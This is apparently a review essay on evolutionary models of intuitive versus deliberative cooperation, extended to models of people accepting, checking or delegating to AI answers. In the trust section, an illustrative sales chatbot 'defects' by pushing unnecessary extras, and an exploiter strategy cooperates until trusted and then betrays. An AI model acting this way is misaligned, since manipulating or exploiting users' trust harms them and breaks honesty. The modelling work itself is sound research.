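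The reason is easiest to see with only two possible costs. Suppose that deliberating costs 0.1 in 70% of encounters and 1 in the rest, that 20% of games are repeated, and that *B* = 4 and *K* = 1 as before. If everyone deliberates only when it costs 0.1, a partner in a repeated game cooperates 70% of the time. Deliberating then gains 0.2 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.42 on average, so it is worthwhile when it costs 0.1 but not when it costs 1.

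When deliberating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the agent has to rely on intuition. Cooperating would gain the same 0.42 on average but lose 0.8, because 80% of games are one-shot, so its intuition should be to defect. Dual-process defectors are stable as a population in these conditions and also do better than intuitive defectors at an even split.

If costs were instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.74, the average cost would still be 0.37, but deliberation would die out. With this uniform distribution, halving everyone's threshold halves how often they deliberate, which halves the gain from deliberating, so the decline never stops. In the two-cost example, a threshold can fall from 0.42 to just above 0.1 without changing how often anyone deliberates, so the gain from deliberating stays at 0.42 and the threshold rises again.

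A hump-shaped distribution has this property to a lesser degree, because few costs lie far above the hump. For example, if costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15, dual-process defectors can settle at a threshold of about 0.53 and deliberate in almost nine encounters out of ten. However, they must make up about 60% of the population before they can spread, so intuitive defectors would still win if the two types started in equal numbers. Lower deliberation costs would reduce the share that dual-process defectors need.

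According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Article by Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen in Nature Human Behavior* (2017), Bear and Rand published a comment in the same issue. Rand has since accepted the article's main point. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) acknowledge that the uniform distribution is a simplifying assumption, and that under other distributions, agents who defect by intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate can succeed.

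The word "never" is therefore too strong, but much of the original result still holds. Dual-process cooperators can still evolve, which is a good explanation for why people might help strangers on impulse. Deliberation still does not increase cooperation in one-shot games, as long as agents meet at random. Dual-process defectors defect in those games whether or not they deliberate, and deliberation makes them more cooperative only when cooperation serves their own interests.

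Which type to expect depends on how the cost of thinking varies in real life, and nobody has measured this. A cost that is usually low but occasionally very high seems at least as plausible as a uniformly distributed one. For example, someone may normally have time to think but sometimes face an emergency. Experimenters can also tell the two types apart by making people think. This should change a dual-process cooperator's behaviour only in one-shot games, where they should cooperate less, and a dual-process defector's only in repeated games, where they should cooperate more.

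### Waiting and choosing not to know

Jagau and van Veelen relaxed two other restrictions. In Bear and Rand's model, an agent commits to tit-for-tat or to constant defection at the start. According to the seminar announcement, if agents can instead adjust as they go, there are equilibria in which nobody deliberates about whether the game is repeated, and agents wait to see whether there is another round. This undermines the assumption that agents must give up some of their payoff to learn about the game. For example, a shopkeeper who is polite to a new customer soon finds out whether the customer comes back, and loses little if the customer doesn't.

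The other extension lets agents see whether their partners deliberate. An agent can then gain by choosing not to deliberate, because a partner who sees it stop and think has reason to expect defection. For instance, a friend who agrees to help before asking how long it will take seems more reliable than one who asks first. Jagau and van Veelen found that this strategic ignorance makes full cooperation possible under a wider range of conditions. In Bear and Rand's model, intuition is useful only because it takes less effort than deliberation, but when others can see it, it is also useful as evidence of how a person will behave.

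### Errors in deliberation and clues for intuition

Bear and Rand assumed that deliberation is always right and that intuition ignores all information about the game. Bear, Kagan and Rand relaxed both assumptions in 2017. They also interpreted the repeated game more broadly, as any situation in which cooperating can benefit a player because of later consequences such as reputation or punishment.

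Suppose deliberation identifies the game correctly with probability *y*. It can go wrong because people lack information, such as whether they will meet someone again, or because they get confused. For a dual-process cooperator, errors reduce the value of deliberating in two ways. It now avoids the cost of cooperating in only a fraction *y* of one-shot games. It also sometimes mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game, defects, and loses the benefit of mutual cooperation. The best threshold becomes

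*T* = (1 − *r*)*Ky* − *r*(1 − *y*)(*B* − *K*)[1 − (1 − *y*)*T*/*d*],

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The square bracket is the chance that the partner does not make the same mistake.

Even a small error rate in deliberation has a large effect. With *r* = 0.5 and the default values, the threshold is 0.5 if deliberation is always right and about 0.30 if it is right 90% of the time. Once repeated games make up 75% of encounters, agents with this error rate stop deliberating and always cooperate, because mistakenly defecting against a long-term partner loses 3, while mistakenly helping a stranger loses only 1.

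The size of the benefit, *B*, now affects the threshold too, which it doesn't do when deliberation is perfect. If deliberation is right 90% of the time and half of all games are repeated, raising *B* from 4 to 6 lowers the threshold from 0.30 to about 0.21 and raises the probability of cooperating in a one-shot game from 73% to 82%. The agents help strangers more when the help is worth more, even though they don't care about their partners, so a researcher who saw this pattern in people could easily mistake it for altruism.

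This effect depends on the kind of error. Bear and colleagues mention that people sometimes deliberate only to justify what they already wanted to do, but in their equation errors are equally likely in either direction. If a dual-process cooperator's errors always favoured its first impulse, it would never mistakenly defect against a long-term partner, so deliberation would sometimes be useless but never harmful. The threshold would then be (1 − *r*)*Ky*, or 0.45 in the example instead of 0.30, and would again not depend on the size of the benefit.

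Bear and colleagues also made intuition sensitive to cues, such as whether a person seems to belong to the agent's own group. In their example, intuition identifies the game correctly 75% of the time and deliberation is always right. This allows a new strategy, the dual-process attender, whose intuitive response is to cooperate when the game seems repeated and defect when it seems one-shot. As repeated games become more common, the favoured strategy changes from the intuitive defector to the attender, and then to the dual-process cooperator.

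Selection can favour ignoring useful clues because of the same imbalance between the two mistakes. Suppose an agent among dual-process cooperators has an intuition that the game is one-shot. If it cooperates anyway, it gains 3 if the clue is wrong and the game is repeated, and loses 1 if the clue is right. With clues that are 75% accurate, these chances are in the ratio 0.25*r* to 0.75(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when 0.75*r* > 0.75(1 − *r*), or *r* > 0.5. Agents in this situation have simple intuitions because they do better by ignoring the clues, and more accurate clues would help them only if the improvement were considerable.

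The attender is also an exception to Bear and Rand's original claim, and this exception does not require an unusual distribution of costs. When the attender acts on intuition, it mistakes a quarter of repeated games for one-shot games and defects in them. Deliberation corrects these mistakes, so it increases cooperation in repeated games while still reducing it in one-shot games.

### Why two network models disagree

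All these agents meet at random, but people mostly deal with the same few friends, neighbours and colleagues. Mosleh and Rand put 100 agents in a network where each plays only with its neighbours. From time to time, an agent adopts the strategy of one of its neighbours, usually one with a high payoff. When agents had fewer neighbours, dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of *r* and deliberated less. The results were very similar in rings, random networks and networks where a few agents have many connections.

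They explain this by assortment, the tendency of similar agents to meet. A strategy that spreads by copying forms clusters, and in a sparse network the agents in a cluster mostly play with one another. Cooperators in a cluster benefit from one another's help, which defectors do not receive.

Assortment also explains why they deliberate less. Bear's code includes a parameter for it, *a*, the probability that an agent's partner has its own strategy instead of being drawn at random. If a strategy's threshold rises a little, its members defect in more one-shot games. Each defection saves *K*, but with probability *a* the partner has the same strategy and is also defecting more, which reduces the agent's payoff by *B* each time. The best threshold is therefore

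*T* = (1 − *r*)(*K* − *aB*).

With *r* = 0.6 and the default values, the threshold falls from 0.4 when partners meet at random to 0.24 when *a* is 0.1. It reaches zero when *a* is *K*/*B*, or 0.25. In the networks, selection favoured cooperation at every value of *r* once agents had fewer than *B*/*K* neighbours (four here). This partly answers Myrseth and Wollbrant, because cooperation can then survive even when every game is one-shot.

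Six years later, Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2024), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, used the same games, payoffs and number of agents, and similar networks. Dual-process cooperators again replaced intuitive defectors as repeated games became more common, but having fewer neighbours made this harder, the opposite of the earlier result. With two neighbours each, agents did not switch to intuitive cooperation until more than half of all games were repeated.

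The models differ mainly in how agents learn. Mosleh and Rand's agents copy successful neighbours, while Mastrandrea and colleagues' agents learn from their own payoffs. After each round, an agent of the second type checks whether cooperating or defecting earned it more on average, and raises the probability of the better choice by 0.1. It makes separate comparisons for intuition and for each kind of game it has identified by deliberating. It adjusts its threshold similarly, by comparing what it earned with and without deliberating.

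When players learn from their own payoffs, strategies do not spread from neighbour to neighbour and form clusters, so sparse networks lose their advantage. The absence of clusters does not explain why having few neighbours is a disadvantage, and Mastrandrea and colleagues leave that question to future research.

A likely reason is that an agent with few neighbours compares very few games. An agent with two neighbours can compare cooperation with defection only in rounds when it cooperates with one and defects with the other. It then moves by 0.1 towards whichever choice earned more, however small the difference. Losing 1 to a defector therefore has as much influence as gaining 3 from a cooperator. An agent with 40 neighbours compares averages over many games, which reflect the size of gains and losses.

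The payoffs allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that neighbours cooperate half the time, as they do on average at the start of a run, and that the kind of game varies independently from pair to pair. If an agent acts on intuition and has two neighbours, cooperation wins more comparisons than it loses only when *r* is above 0.56. With very many neighbours, this threshold falls to 0.4. This estimate ignores how neighbours change during the run, but it matches the direction of the result and the late switch with two neighbours.

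Agents that learned from their own payoffs also had thresholds about twice as high as Mosleh and Rand's for almost every value of *r*. (The printed rule has agents deliberate when the cost is above their threshold. This must be a misprint, because they raise the threshold when deliberating benefits them.) The absence of clusters may explain some of the difference, since clusters make deliberation less valuable, but it can't explain all of it, because the difference was also present in dense networks, where clusters matter little even when agents copy one another.

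Small communities should therefore encourage intuitive cooperation if people copy the habits of successful neighbours, but may discourage it if people learn by trial and error. People do both, so neither paper shows what having few neighbours does to cooperation in general. A prediction about real communities would have to begin with evidence of how their members learn.

### Optimism in the centipede game

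In Bear and Rand's model, deliberation is limited because it lowers an agent's payoff. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) imposed no such penalty in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, and found that selection still kept reasoning shallow. Selection also favoured agents that reasoned with an optimistic bias.

They used the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. At the last step, the player to move does better by taking. The other player can foresee this and should take one step earlier, and the same argument applies to every step before that. A player who assumes everyone reasons this way takes at the first opportunity. In experiments, people rarely do so,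 especially when the pot grows.

For example, if the player who takes gets 80% of the pot, taking at once gives the first player 0.4. If the first player passes, they get 0.2 if the other player takes, or can take 1.6 if the other player also passes. Passing is therefore better if the other player has more than a one in seven chance of passing.

Saponara and colleagues' agents differ in how many steps ahead they reason. An agent that does not reason aims for its own highest payoff and ignores what the other player might do. A level-1 agent looks for the best reply to such a player, a level-2 agent for the best reply to a level-1 agent, and so on. Each step of reasoning is subject to error, and a parameter, ε, sets the amount. Unbiased agents err in any direction, optimistic agents towards ending the game later, and pessimistic agents towards ending it sooner. Fully rational agents, which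 the model also includes, always take the pot as early as possible.

The researchers fitted the model to two sets of experimental data to choose realistic values of ε. The first gave an ε of about 0.19, at which optimistic level-1 agents took over the whole population under strong selection. The second gave about 0.06, at which optimists made up more than 60% of the population under strong selection and most agents reasoned two steps ahead. The fully rational strategy never became established, and agents that reasoned four or five steps ahead disappeared in both cases because each step added to earlier errors.

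Optimists do well because the possible gains from passing are much larger than the possible losses. Their expectations are also partly self-fulfilling, since a game between two optimists lasts longer. The advantage grew with the length of the game, which Saponara and colleagues varied from four to eight steps. However, if errors were too frequent, agents did better by not reasoning at all.

The unbiased agents also make mistakes, and theirs are as likely to end the game too early as too late. The model shows that when reasoning is unreliable, it helps to err toward the larger payoffs. The result depends heavily on these mistakes. Saponara and colleagues note that in an earlier model by Rand and Nowak, in which agents followed fixed strategies without errors in reasoning, taking the pot at once prevailed under strong selection. A pot that doubles at every step also rewards optimism unusually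 well, and many real exchanges do not grow like this.

Errors can make less thinking the better choice even when thinking takes no time or effort, both in the centipede game and in Bear, Kagan and Rand's model. The foraging and feedback models leave out this effect because they assume that controlled agents always decide well.

### Why agents mix and populations do not cycle

Automatic and controlled foragers can coexist as separate types. In Bear and Rand's model, each agent uses both processes, deliberating when that takes little effort and relying on intuition when it would take a lot. Selection adjusts a single threshold for switching between the two, rather than the shares of two types.

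Every dual-process cooperator has the same best threshold because the value of deliberating, (1 − *r*)*K*, doesn't depend on what others do. Defecting in a one-shot game saves *K* whatever the partner does. An agent therefore gains nothing by deliberating more when others deliberate less, and rare types have no advantage that could keep different types in the population.

In some variants, the value of deliberating depends on what others do. A dual-process defector gains more by deliberating if its partners deliberate more, because they are then more likely to cooperate. This makes agents more alike and can give a population two stable states, one with a lot of deliberation and one with none. Cycles would require deliberation to reduce its own benefit after a delay.

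Delayed feedback of this kind produces the cycles in the models of Rand and Toupo, but in the cooperation models, *r*, *B* and *K* stay the same however agents behave. The share of cooperators does not affect how common repeated games are. Random mutations can still move a small population back and forth between defection and cooperation, but only at irregular intervals.

The centipede model is an exception to the first of these patterns because it can produce a stable mix of different agents. With ε at 0.19 and weak selection, the three most common strategies formed a loop in which a single mutant of each strategy could invade a population of the next. But when Saponara and colleagues modeled these three strategies with the replicator equation, the population settled at 60% optimistic level-1 agents and 40% agents that did not reason, instead of cycling indefinitely.

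Cycles of cooperation might appear if *r* responded to behaviour. If widespread cooperation made people more willing to deal with strangers, one-shot encounters would slowly become more common, and dual-process cooperators would erode the conditions that favour them, much as planners do in the feedback models. If cooperation instead led people to form lasting relationships, *r* would rise and cooperators would become harder to displace. Mosleh and Rand suggest letting *r* vary with an agent's position in the network, because people in close-knit communities are more likely to meet again. Letting *r* also change over time would connect the two groups of models.

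## Models of populations that can accept or check AI answers

An AI tool gives people a third option besides answering from habit or working out the answer themselves. If they accept its answer unchecked, they decide quickly and with little effort, as automatic agents do. But the answer may still fit the situation, because the tool responds to the details of the question. AI therefore weakens the trade-off between speed and flexibility that the evolutionary models are built on, and it is unclear whether quick or careful people gain more from it.

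No published model seems to include an AI tool in the equations for automatic and controlled agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that evolutionary models of cognition, including those of intuitive decisions, do not yet cover societies in which people interact with AI agents. The closest existing models are about whether people check a machine or trust it. The general feedback model can still show what a tool's effect would depend on.

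### An AI tool in the general feedback model

In the basic version of that model, the payoff advantage of control can rise as high as 1. One of the variants that Rand and colleagues studied has an adjustable maximum, *P*, so an automatic agent in the harshest world earns 1 − *P* instead of nothing. The balance point is then

*x*\* = (*P* − *w* − *c*)/(*P* − *w*) = 1 − *c*/(*P* − *w*),

and planners can survive only if *P* is greater than *c* + *w*.

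An AI tool could lower *c* by doing some of the work of deliberating, such as finding sources or laying out the options. It could also lower *P* by giving better answers to people who do not deliberate. The table illustrates both effects with *w* = 0.15, but its values are not published results. Nobody has measured how much any tool changes *c* or *P*.

| What the tool does | *P* | *c* | Share of planners, *x*\* | Everyone's payoff at the balance point |
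|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Makes deliberation cheaper | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Improves results without deliberation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Does both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Planners become more common if the tool reduces *c* by a larger percentage than it reduces *P* − *w*, and less common if it reduces *c* by a smaller percentage. Lowering *c* from 0.5 to 0.3 is a 40% cut, and a fall in *P* from 1 to 0.66 would cancel its effect exactly.

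In the last column, a tool that helps only automatic agents leaves everyone slightly worse off, with a payoff of 0.38 instead of 0.41. Automatic agents gain at first and spread, but with fewer planners the surroundings deteriorate until the two types again earn the same. By then more automatic agents are interfering with planners, so both types earn less than before. If *w* were zero, everyone would earn 1 − *c* at the balance point, however much the tool helped automatic agents.

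This resembles Rogers' paradox, a result from 1988. People who copy others avoid the effort of learning for themselves, but copying works only while enough people still learn on their own. Copying therefore spreads until it does no better than learning, and the population ends up with the same average fitness as if everyone had learned alone. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) replaces the people being copied with an AI system that returns the average of what the population knew one step earlier.

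In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), simulated people choose among about 1,000 ways of learning, whether alone, from one another or from one of three AI systems. The population's adaptation to a changing world settles at 0.578, almost the same as for people who only learn alone. Adaptation improves when each learner has a suitable source to learn from.

Both the paradox and the illustration assume that useful knowledge comes from people's own efforts. An AI system that makes discoveries itself could improve the environment even if nobody deliberated, so the payoff of automatic agents would not necessarily fall back as they spread.

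### Accepting, checking or working alone

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who can check an AI's answers, which is not a separate option in the feedback model. In each of 100 steps, a person faces a task and either works alone, accepts an AI answer unchecked, or checks it. An AI answer earns 1 if it is correct, ½ if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong.

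Write *q*_C, *q*_P and *q*_W for the probabilities that a person assigns to these three outcomes. The expected payoffs are

*U*(alone) = *g* − cost of solving the task

*U*(accept) = *q*_C + ½*q*_P − *k*

*U*(verify) = *q*_C + ½(1 + *m*)*q*_P + *e g q*_W − *k* − *v*.

Here *g* is the person's chance of solving the task alone, *k* is the cost of using the AI, and *v* is the cost of checking. Checking corrects a partly correct answer with probability *m* and detects a wrong answer with probability *e*. A person who detects a wrong answer still has to solve the task alone, and succeeds with probability *g*.

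Subtracting the second payoff from the third shows that checking is worthwhile when

½*m q*_P + *e g q*_W > *v*.

Suppose a person expects 20% of answers to be partly correct and 40% to be wrong, with *m* = 0.5, *e* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.4. Checking then gains 0.05 + 0.096 = 0.146. Biswas sets *v* to 0.2 times the difficulty of the task, which is 0.15 for a typical hard task, so this person does slightly better by accepting the answer unchecked. Someone who could solve 80% of such tasks alone would gain 0.242 and should check. Checking is therefore most useful to people who can already solve most of the tasks themselves, because finding an error is worth little to someone who cannot correct it.

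People in the simulation usually choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of each choice is proportional to e^(θ*U*), where *U* is the option's value and θ measures how decisive people are. When θ is 10, its usual value, they choose an option that is better by 0.1 about 2.7 times as often as the alternative.

They also learn about the AI, each in effect keeping a running count of its correct, partly correct and wrong answers. Checking an answer adds a relatively large amount to the count for its true category. Accepting an answer without checking adds a smaller amount, which may go to a better category than the answer deserves because an unchecked error can look right. People who stop checking therefore learn less about the AI and tend to overrate it. With a poor AI, average trust (the score people expect from it) ended at 0.534 among people who did not check and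 0.497 among those who did.

Biswas measures overreliance by counting 1 for each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked and ½ for each partly correct one, then averaging over all tasks. When people learned only from their own experience, this average ranged from 0.03 for a good AI on easy tasks to 0.28 for a poor AI on hard ones.

The next simulations placed people in a network and used the poor AI and hard tasks. Learning from one another's experiences made people's trust more alike but left overreliance at 0.30 to 0.31, whatever the shape of the network. This is because if two people with trust of 0.4 and 0.8 move equally far towards each other, their average stays at 0.6. The average can change if well-connected people pass on opinions instead of experiences. When the best-connected people started with the least trust, overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

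Seeing what other people do had a much larger effect. Biswas raised the payoff from accepting by *s* times the share of a person's neighbours who had just accepted an answer unchecked. With no decline in the quality of the AI or in people's ability, overreliance rose from about 0.30 without visible peer behaviour to about 0.51 with it, and checking fell from 29% of decisions to less than 1%.

### When checking could collapse suddenly

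A collapse could in principle be abrupt. To see when, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. Let *u* be the share who accept and *h* the advantage of being careful, leaving aside the influence of peers. The population is in balance when

*u* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(*su* − *h*))).

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in *u*, and its steepest slope is θ*s*/4. Two stable outcomes can exist only if the curve crosses the line where both sides are equal at three points. That line has slope 1, and the curve must be steeper than it somewhere, so θ*s* must be greater than 4. A small change in *s* or *h* can then eliminate one outcome and move the whole population to the other.

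The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because *h* must also lie in the right range. With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, θ*s* is 6, but there are two stable outcomes only if *h* is between about 0.26 and 0.34. At *h* = 0.3, the share of the population that accepts AI answers without checking settles at either 7% or 93%, depending on its starting value.

The simulations showed no such jump. Checking declined smoothly as *s* rose, and populations ended up in the same state whether they started with high or low trust, even when Biswas raised θ to 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and changes in *h* as people learn, all of which blur the threshold.

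The published figures also suggest a simpler reason. Overreliance is about 0.52 when almost everyone accepts, so a starting level of 0.30 implies that about 58% accept even without peer influence. In the two-option equation, this corresponds to an *h* of about −0.03, far below the range needed for a jump. On average, these people had no private reason to be careful, so the group had no stable careful state to begin with. A sudden collapse would be more likely in a group whose members have good reasons to check but are very sensitive to what colleagues do.

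### Ways to bring checking back

Biswas also tested three remedies, starting from a population in which unchecked use was visible and *s* was 0.3. In the table, regret is the payoff people lose by not choosing the best option.

| Condition | Overreliance | Share of decisions checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Checking made visible too | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
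| Influence of unchecked use cut to 60% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Checking cost cut by three-quarters | not stated | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier, but the comparison is uneven. Visible checking could add up to 1.0 to the payoff from verifying, more than three times the maximum pull of unchecked use, while easier checking added only about 0.11 on a typical hard task. A weaker version of visible checking gave only a partial recovery, and in Biswas's sensitivity analysis, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor in this setting.

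Checking every answer helped here because the AI was poor and the tasks were hard. With a good AI and easy tasks, the same social pressure could make people waste effort checking answers that are rarely wrong.

The regret scores also call for some caution. Biswas reports a regret of 0.441 and an accuracy of 84% for a good AI on hard tasks. Better choices could have raised accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, and savings in effort seem unlikely to account for the rest of the regret.

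### Trust as a way to save checking costs

In Biswas's simulation, people learn from experience and follow the crowd, but they do not copy whoever does best. Evolutionary models of trust include such copying. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat a person's dealings with a machine as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A sales chatbot, for example, cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing unnecessary extras. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the chatbot and defects by insisting on a human.

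Tit-for-tat depends on knowing the partner's previous move, and models usually assume that checking it doesn't reduce the player's payoff. Han and colleagues deduct from that payoff in every round for the check. They add a trusting strategy that starts as tit-for-tat but stops routine checking once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin. It then cooperates and checks only occasionally, and returns to tit-for-tat permanently if it catches the partner defecting. Another strategy exploits this trust by cooperating until its partner trusts it and then always defecting. The model also includes one strategy that always cooperates and one that always defects.

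Trust can be worthwhile under the payoffs from the cooperation models (*B* = 4 and *K* = 1). Suppose each check lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, trust takes three rounds to establish, and a trusting player then checks a quarter of the time. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2.5 per round, while two trusting players each earn 2.85. An exploiter who meets a trusting player gets away with about four defections before being caught and averages only 0.47 per round.

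In a game of five rounds, the exploiter averages 2.9 against a trusting player, more than the 2.65 that two trusting players earn with each other. With these values, betraying a trusting partner is not profitable if the game lasts seven rounds or more.

Agents in Han and colleagues' model copy others with higher payoffs, under the same kind of rule as in Rand and colleagues' simulation of 100 agents. Trusting strategies could outcompete tit-for-tat when the cost of checking was not negligible, and they did best in long relationships of intermediate importance. This is probably because the cost of checking outweighs the benefits of cooperation when little is at stake, while checking is easily worthwhile when a lot is.

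Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model to other two-player dilemmas, including the stag hunt, in which cooperating is a player's best choice if the partner also cooperates. They measured trust by how common the trusting strategy was, separately from how much players cooperated. Trust evolved across a wide range of games. It increased cooperation most where defecting was very tempting and least in the stag hunt.

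Perret and colleagues also let players defect by mistake. A single mistake ends steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. A trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake, so cooperation continues. When the error rate was moderate, trust increased cooperation in every type of game they studied.

This advantage does not carry over to wrong AI answers. Overlooking a colleague's lapse can preserve a valuable relationship, but a chatbot does not retaliate when corrected, so overlooking its error only saves the user time. Occasional checks are also better at detecting a partner who has turned hostile than at catching scattered mistakes. Someone who checks at random a quarter of the time will need only a few rounds to catch a partner who always defects, but will miss three-quarters of isolated errors.

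The trusting strategy also begins with a trial period, which real users may skip. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, argue that people treat language models like pocket calculators and so trust them as they trust calculators, which have proved reliable. The article presents no measurements. If its argument is right, users are trusting AI answers without first doing the checks that make trust safe in the game-theory models.

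### Whether sensible delegation can harm everyone

In the models discussed so far, an unchecked answer harms only the person who accepts it, or the partners in a single relationship. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers harm to everyone else and argues that delegating to AI can make sense for each person but leave them all worse off.

Hila distinguishes five strategies for using AI. In reflective augmentation, people argue with the AI's output and adopt a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it. In collaborative synthesis, they develop an answer with the AI over many turns. In supervisory verification, they check each output before using it, and in instrumental delegation, they accept outputs by default. In selective offloading, they switch among the other four depending on the stakes.

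People switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila expects those who care most about output to drift towards delegation, because errors in fluent answers take longer to notice. Cautious users would come to check selectively. Users who want to understand the subject would delegate more as their trust grew, then delegate less when they found errors.

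In the collective argument, Hila reduces these strategies to two, responsible use and delegation, and gives them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A person does best by delegating while others are responsible, second best when everyone is responsible, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by being responsible while others delegate. Hila assumes this order and does not derive it from data or a simulation.

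A small calculation shows when the order holds. Suppose that checking costs *v*, and that work that nobody checks causes an expected loss of *L* to the person who produced it and *M* to someone else. Each person saves *v* and loses *L* by delegating, so delegation is tempting if *L* is less than *v*. Universal checking is better than universal delegation if *v* is less than *L* + *M*. There is a prisoner's dilemma only if both conditions hold:

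*L* < *v* < *L* + *M*.

For example, with *L* = 0.5, *M* = 1 and *v* = 1, each person loses 1 if both check and 1.5 if neither does. If only one checks, that person loses 2 and the other loses 0.5. The dilemma disappears if *L* is greater than *v*, because checking is then in each person's own interest. If *v* is greater than *L* + *M*, delegating is also best for the group.

Some evidence suggests that the private loss can be large. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues describe a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students given unrestricted help from GPT-4 scored about 48% higher than the control group in maths practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. The students who delegated bore this loss themselves. If people delegate because they do not foresee such a loss, better information or a better-designed tool could help. In the same experiment,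 an AI tutor with safeguards produced no significant loss in the exam. A true prisoner's dilemma would require rules or agreements, because people would keep delegating even if they understood the consequences.

Harm to others is plausible but harder to measure. Powers and colleagues give the example of reference letters. A thoughtful letter used to be good evidence because it took effort to write. If anyone can generate a similar one in 30 seconds, readers stop relying on letters, including those still written with care. In the general feedback model, this would raise *w*, since careless users reduce the rewards of care. Raising *w* from 0.15 to 0.3, with *P* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, lowers the share of planners at the balance point from 41% to 29%.

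Hila goes further and predicts lock-in, in which people keep delegating although its results are getting worse. Written with different letters, the payoff from delegating when *n* people do it is

*U*(*n*) = *Q*(*n*)/*E* + *jn*,

where *Q* is the quality of the results, *E* is the effort they take, and *j* is the benefit from each additional person who works the same way. Quality eventually falls as delegation spreads, because errors accumulate and people lose the ability to spot them.

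This equation alone does not establish lock-in. If quality falls fast enough to reduce *U*, delegation becomes less attractive as it spreads. Unless something also reduces the payoff from checking, some people will return to checking, and the population will settle at a mix of delegating and checking. Lock-in requires that the payoff from checking fall at least as fast as *U*, or that switching back be difficult. Hila gives reasons to expect both, such as careful workers falling behind when most of their competitors produce more, but the equation includes neither condition.

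Hila also describes a possible stable mix, in which a persistent minority of careful users prevents full lock-in. In a third outcome, institutions require people to disclose AI use and document their sources. Small groups may manage this without outside rules because their members can talk to one another and share a goal. Hila models their problem as a coordination game, in which each member does best by following the same standard as the others.

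### How AI use may change the user's own abilities

People's ability to check AI answers is fixed in Biswas's simulation, but in reality it may depend on practice. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model how one person's fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) change. Each helps the other grow, and both tend to fade. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallized intelligence at about 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests, with values chosen to imitate normal ageing.

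AI can strengthen or weaken any of these effects. Its influence is *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1) of the maximum, where *R* is the AI's capability relative to the person's. Jolakoski and colleagues calculate an *R* of 0.54 from benchmark scores, which gives 8% of the maximum influence. At *R* = 1, the influence would be 50% of the maximum, so a more capable AI could have a much larger effect, good or bad.

In their main example, AI makes fluid reasoning fade faster, perhaps because people practise it less, but it also helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is larger than the harm but less than 1.89 times as large, knowledge grows while reasoning declines. If it is more than 1.89 times as large, both improve.

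Knowledge recovers first because the help acts on it directly, whereas reasoning benefits only through the extra knowledge. The figure of 1.89 is the product of the two abilities' fading rates divided by the product of the rates at which they support each other. A harm of 0.5 means that AI can speed up the fading of reasoning by at most half. At that level of harm, a help of 0.25 lowers reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1, while a help of 1.2 raises reasoning by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

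In more extreme settings, where AI greatly weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, both abilities fall. This makes the AI relatively more capable, which strengthens its influence further. Beyond a certain level of AI capability, no stable state with positive knowledge remains.

The model can also produce cycles, but only if AI reverses the usual relationship so that more knowledge reduces reasoning. In one example, a cycle lasts 31.5 years, and fluid intelligence moves between 9 and 43 on a scale where 100 is average. These scores are extremely low for an ordinary adult, so the cycle is a mathematical possibility and not a forecast. It also occurs within one person, whereas the cycles in Rand and colleagues' model come from competition between types.

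In Biswas's formula, the benefit of exposing a wrong answer is proportional to *g*, the person's chance of solving the task alone. If accepting AI answers lowered *g*, checking would become less worthwhile, so people would check less and *g* could fall further. This loop would directly sustain a habit of quick acceptance, but neither model includes it.

### Selection, learning and data

These models use different processes to change behaviour, and only some of them are evolutionary.

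| Model | How behaviour or ability changes | Evolutionary selection? | Use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feedback model with an AI tool | More successful types spread | Yes | None |
| Han and colleagues; Perret and colleagues | Agents copy others with higher payoffs | Yes | None |
| Biswas | People learn from experience and follow peers | No | Compared with known patterns, not fitted |
| Hila | Users adjust to trust, errors, effort and social norms | Not calculated | None |
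| Jolakoski and colleagues | One person's abilities grow or fade | No | Benchmark scores set AI capability; effects of AI not fitted |

None of the models is fitted to data on people using AI, although experimenters have measured how often people accept wrong AI answers. Biswas checks only that the simulation reproduces some familiar patterns, such as people losing trust in a poor AI after seeing its errors. Fitting the simulation would require records of how often people check, how this changes when they see whether colleagues check, and how their trust changes after each choice.

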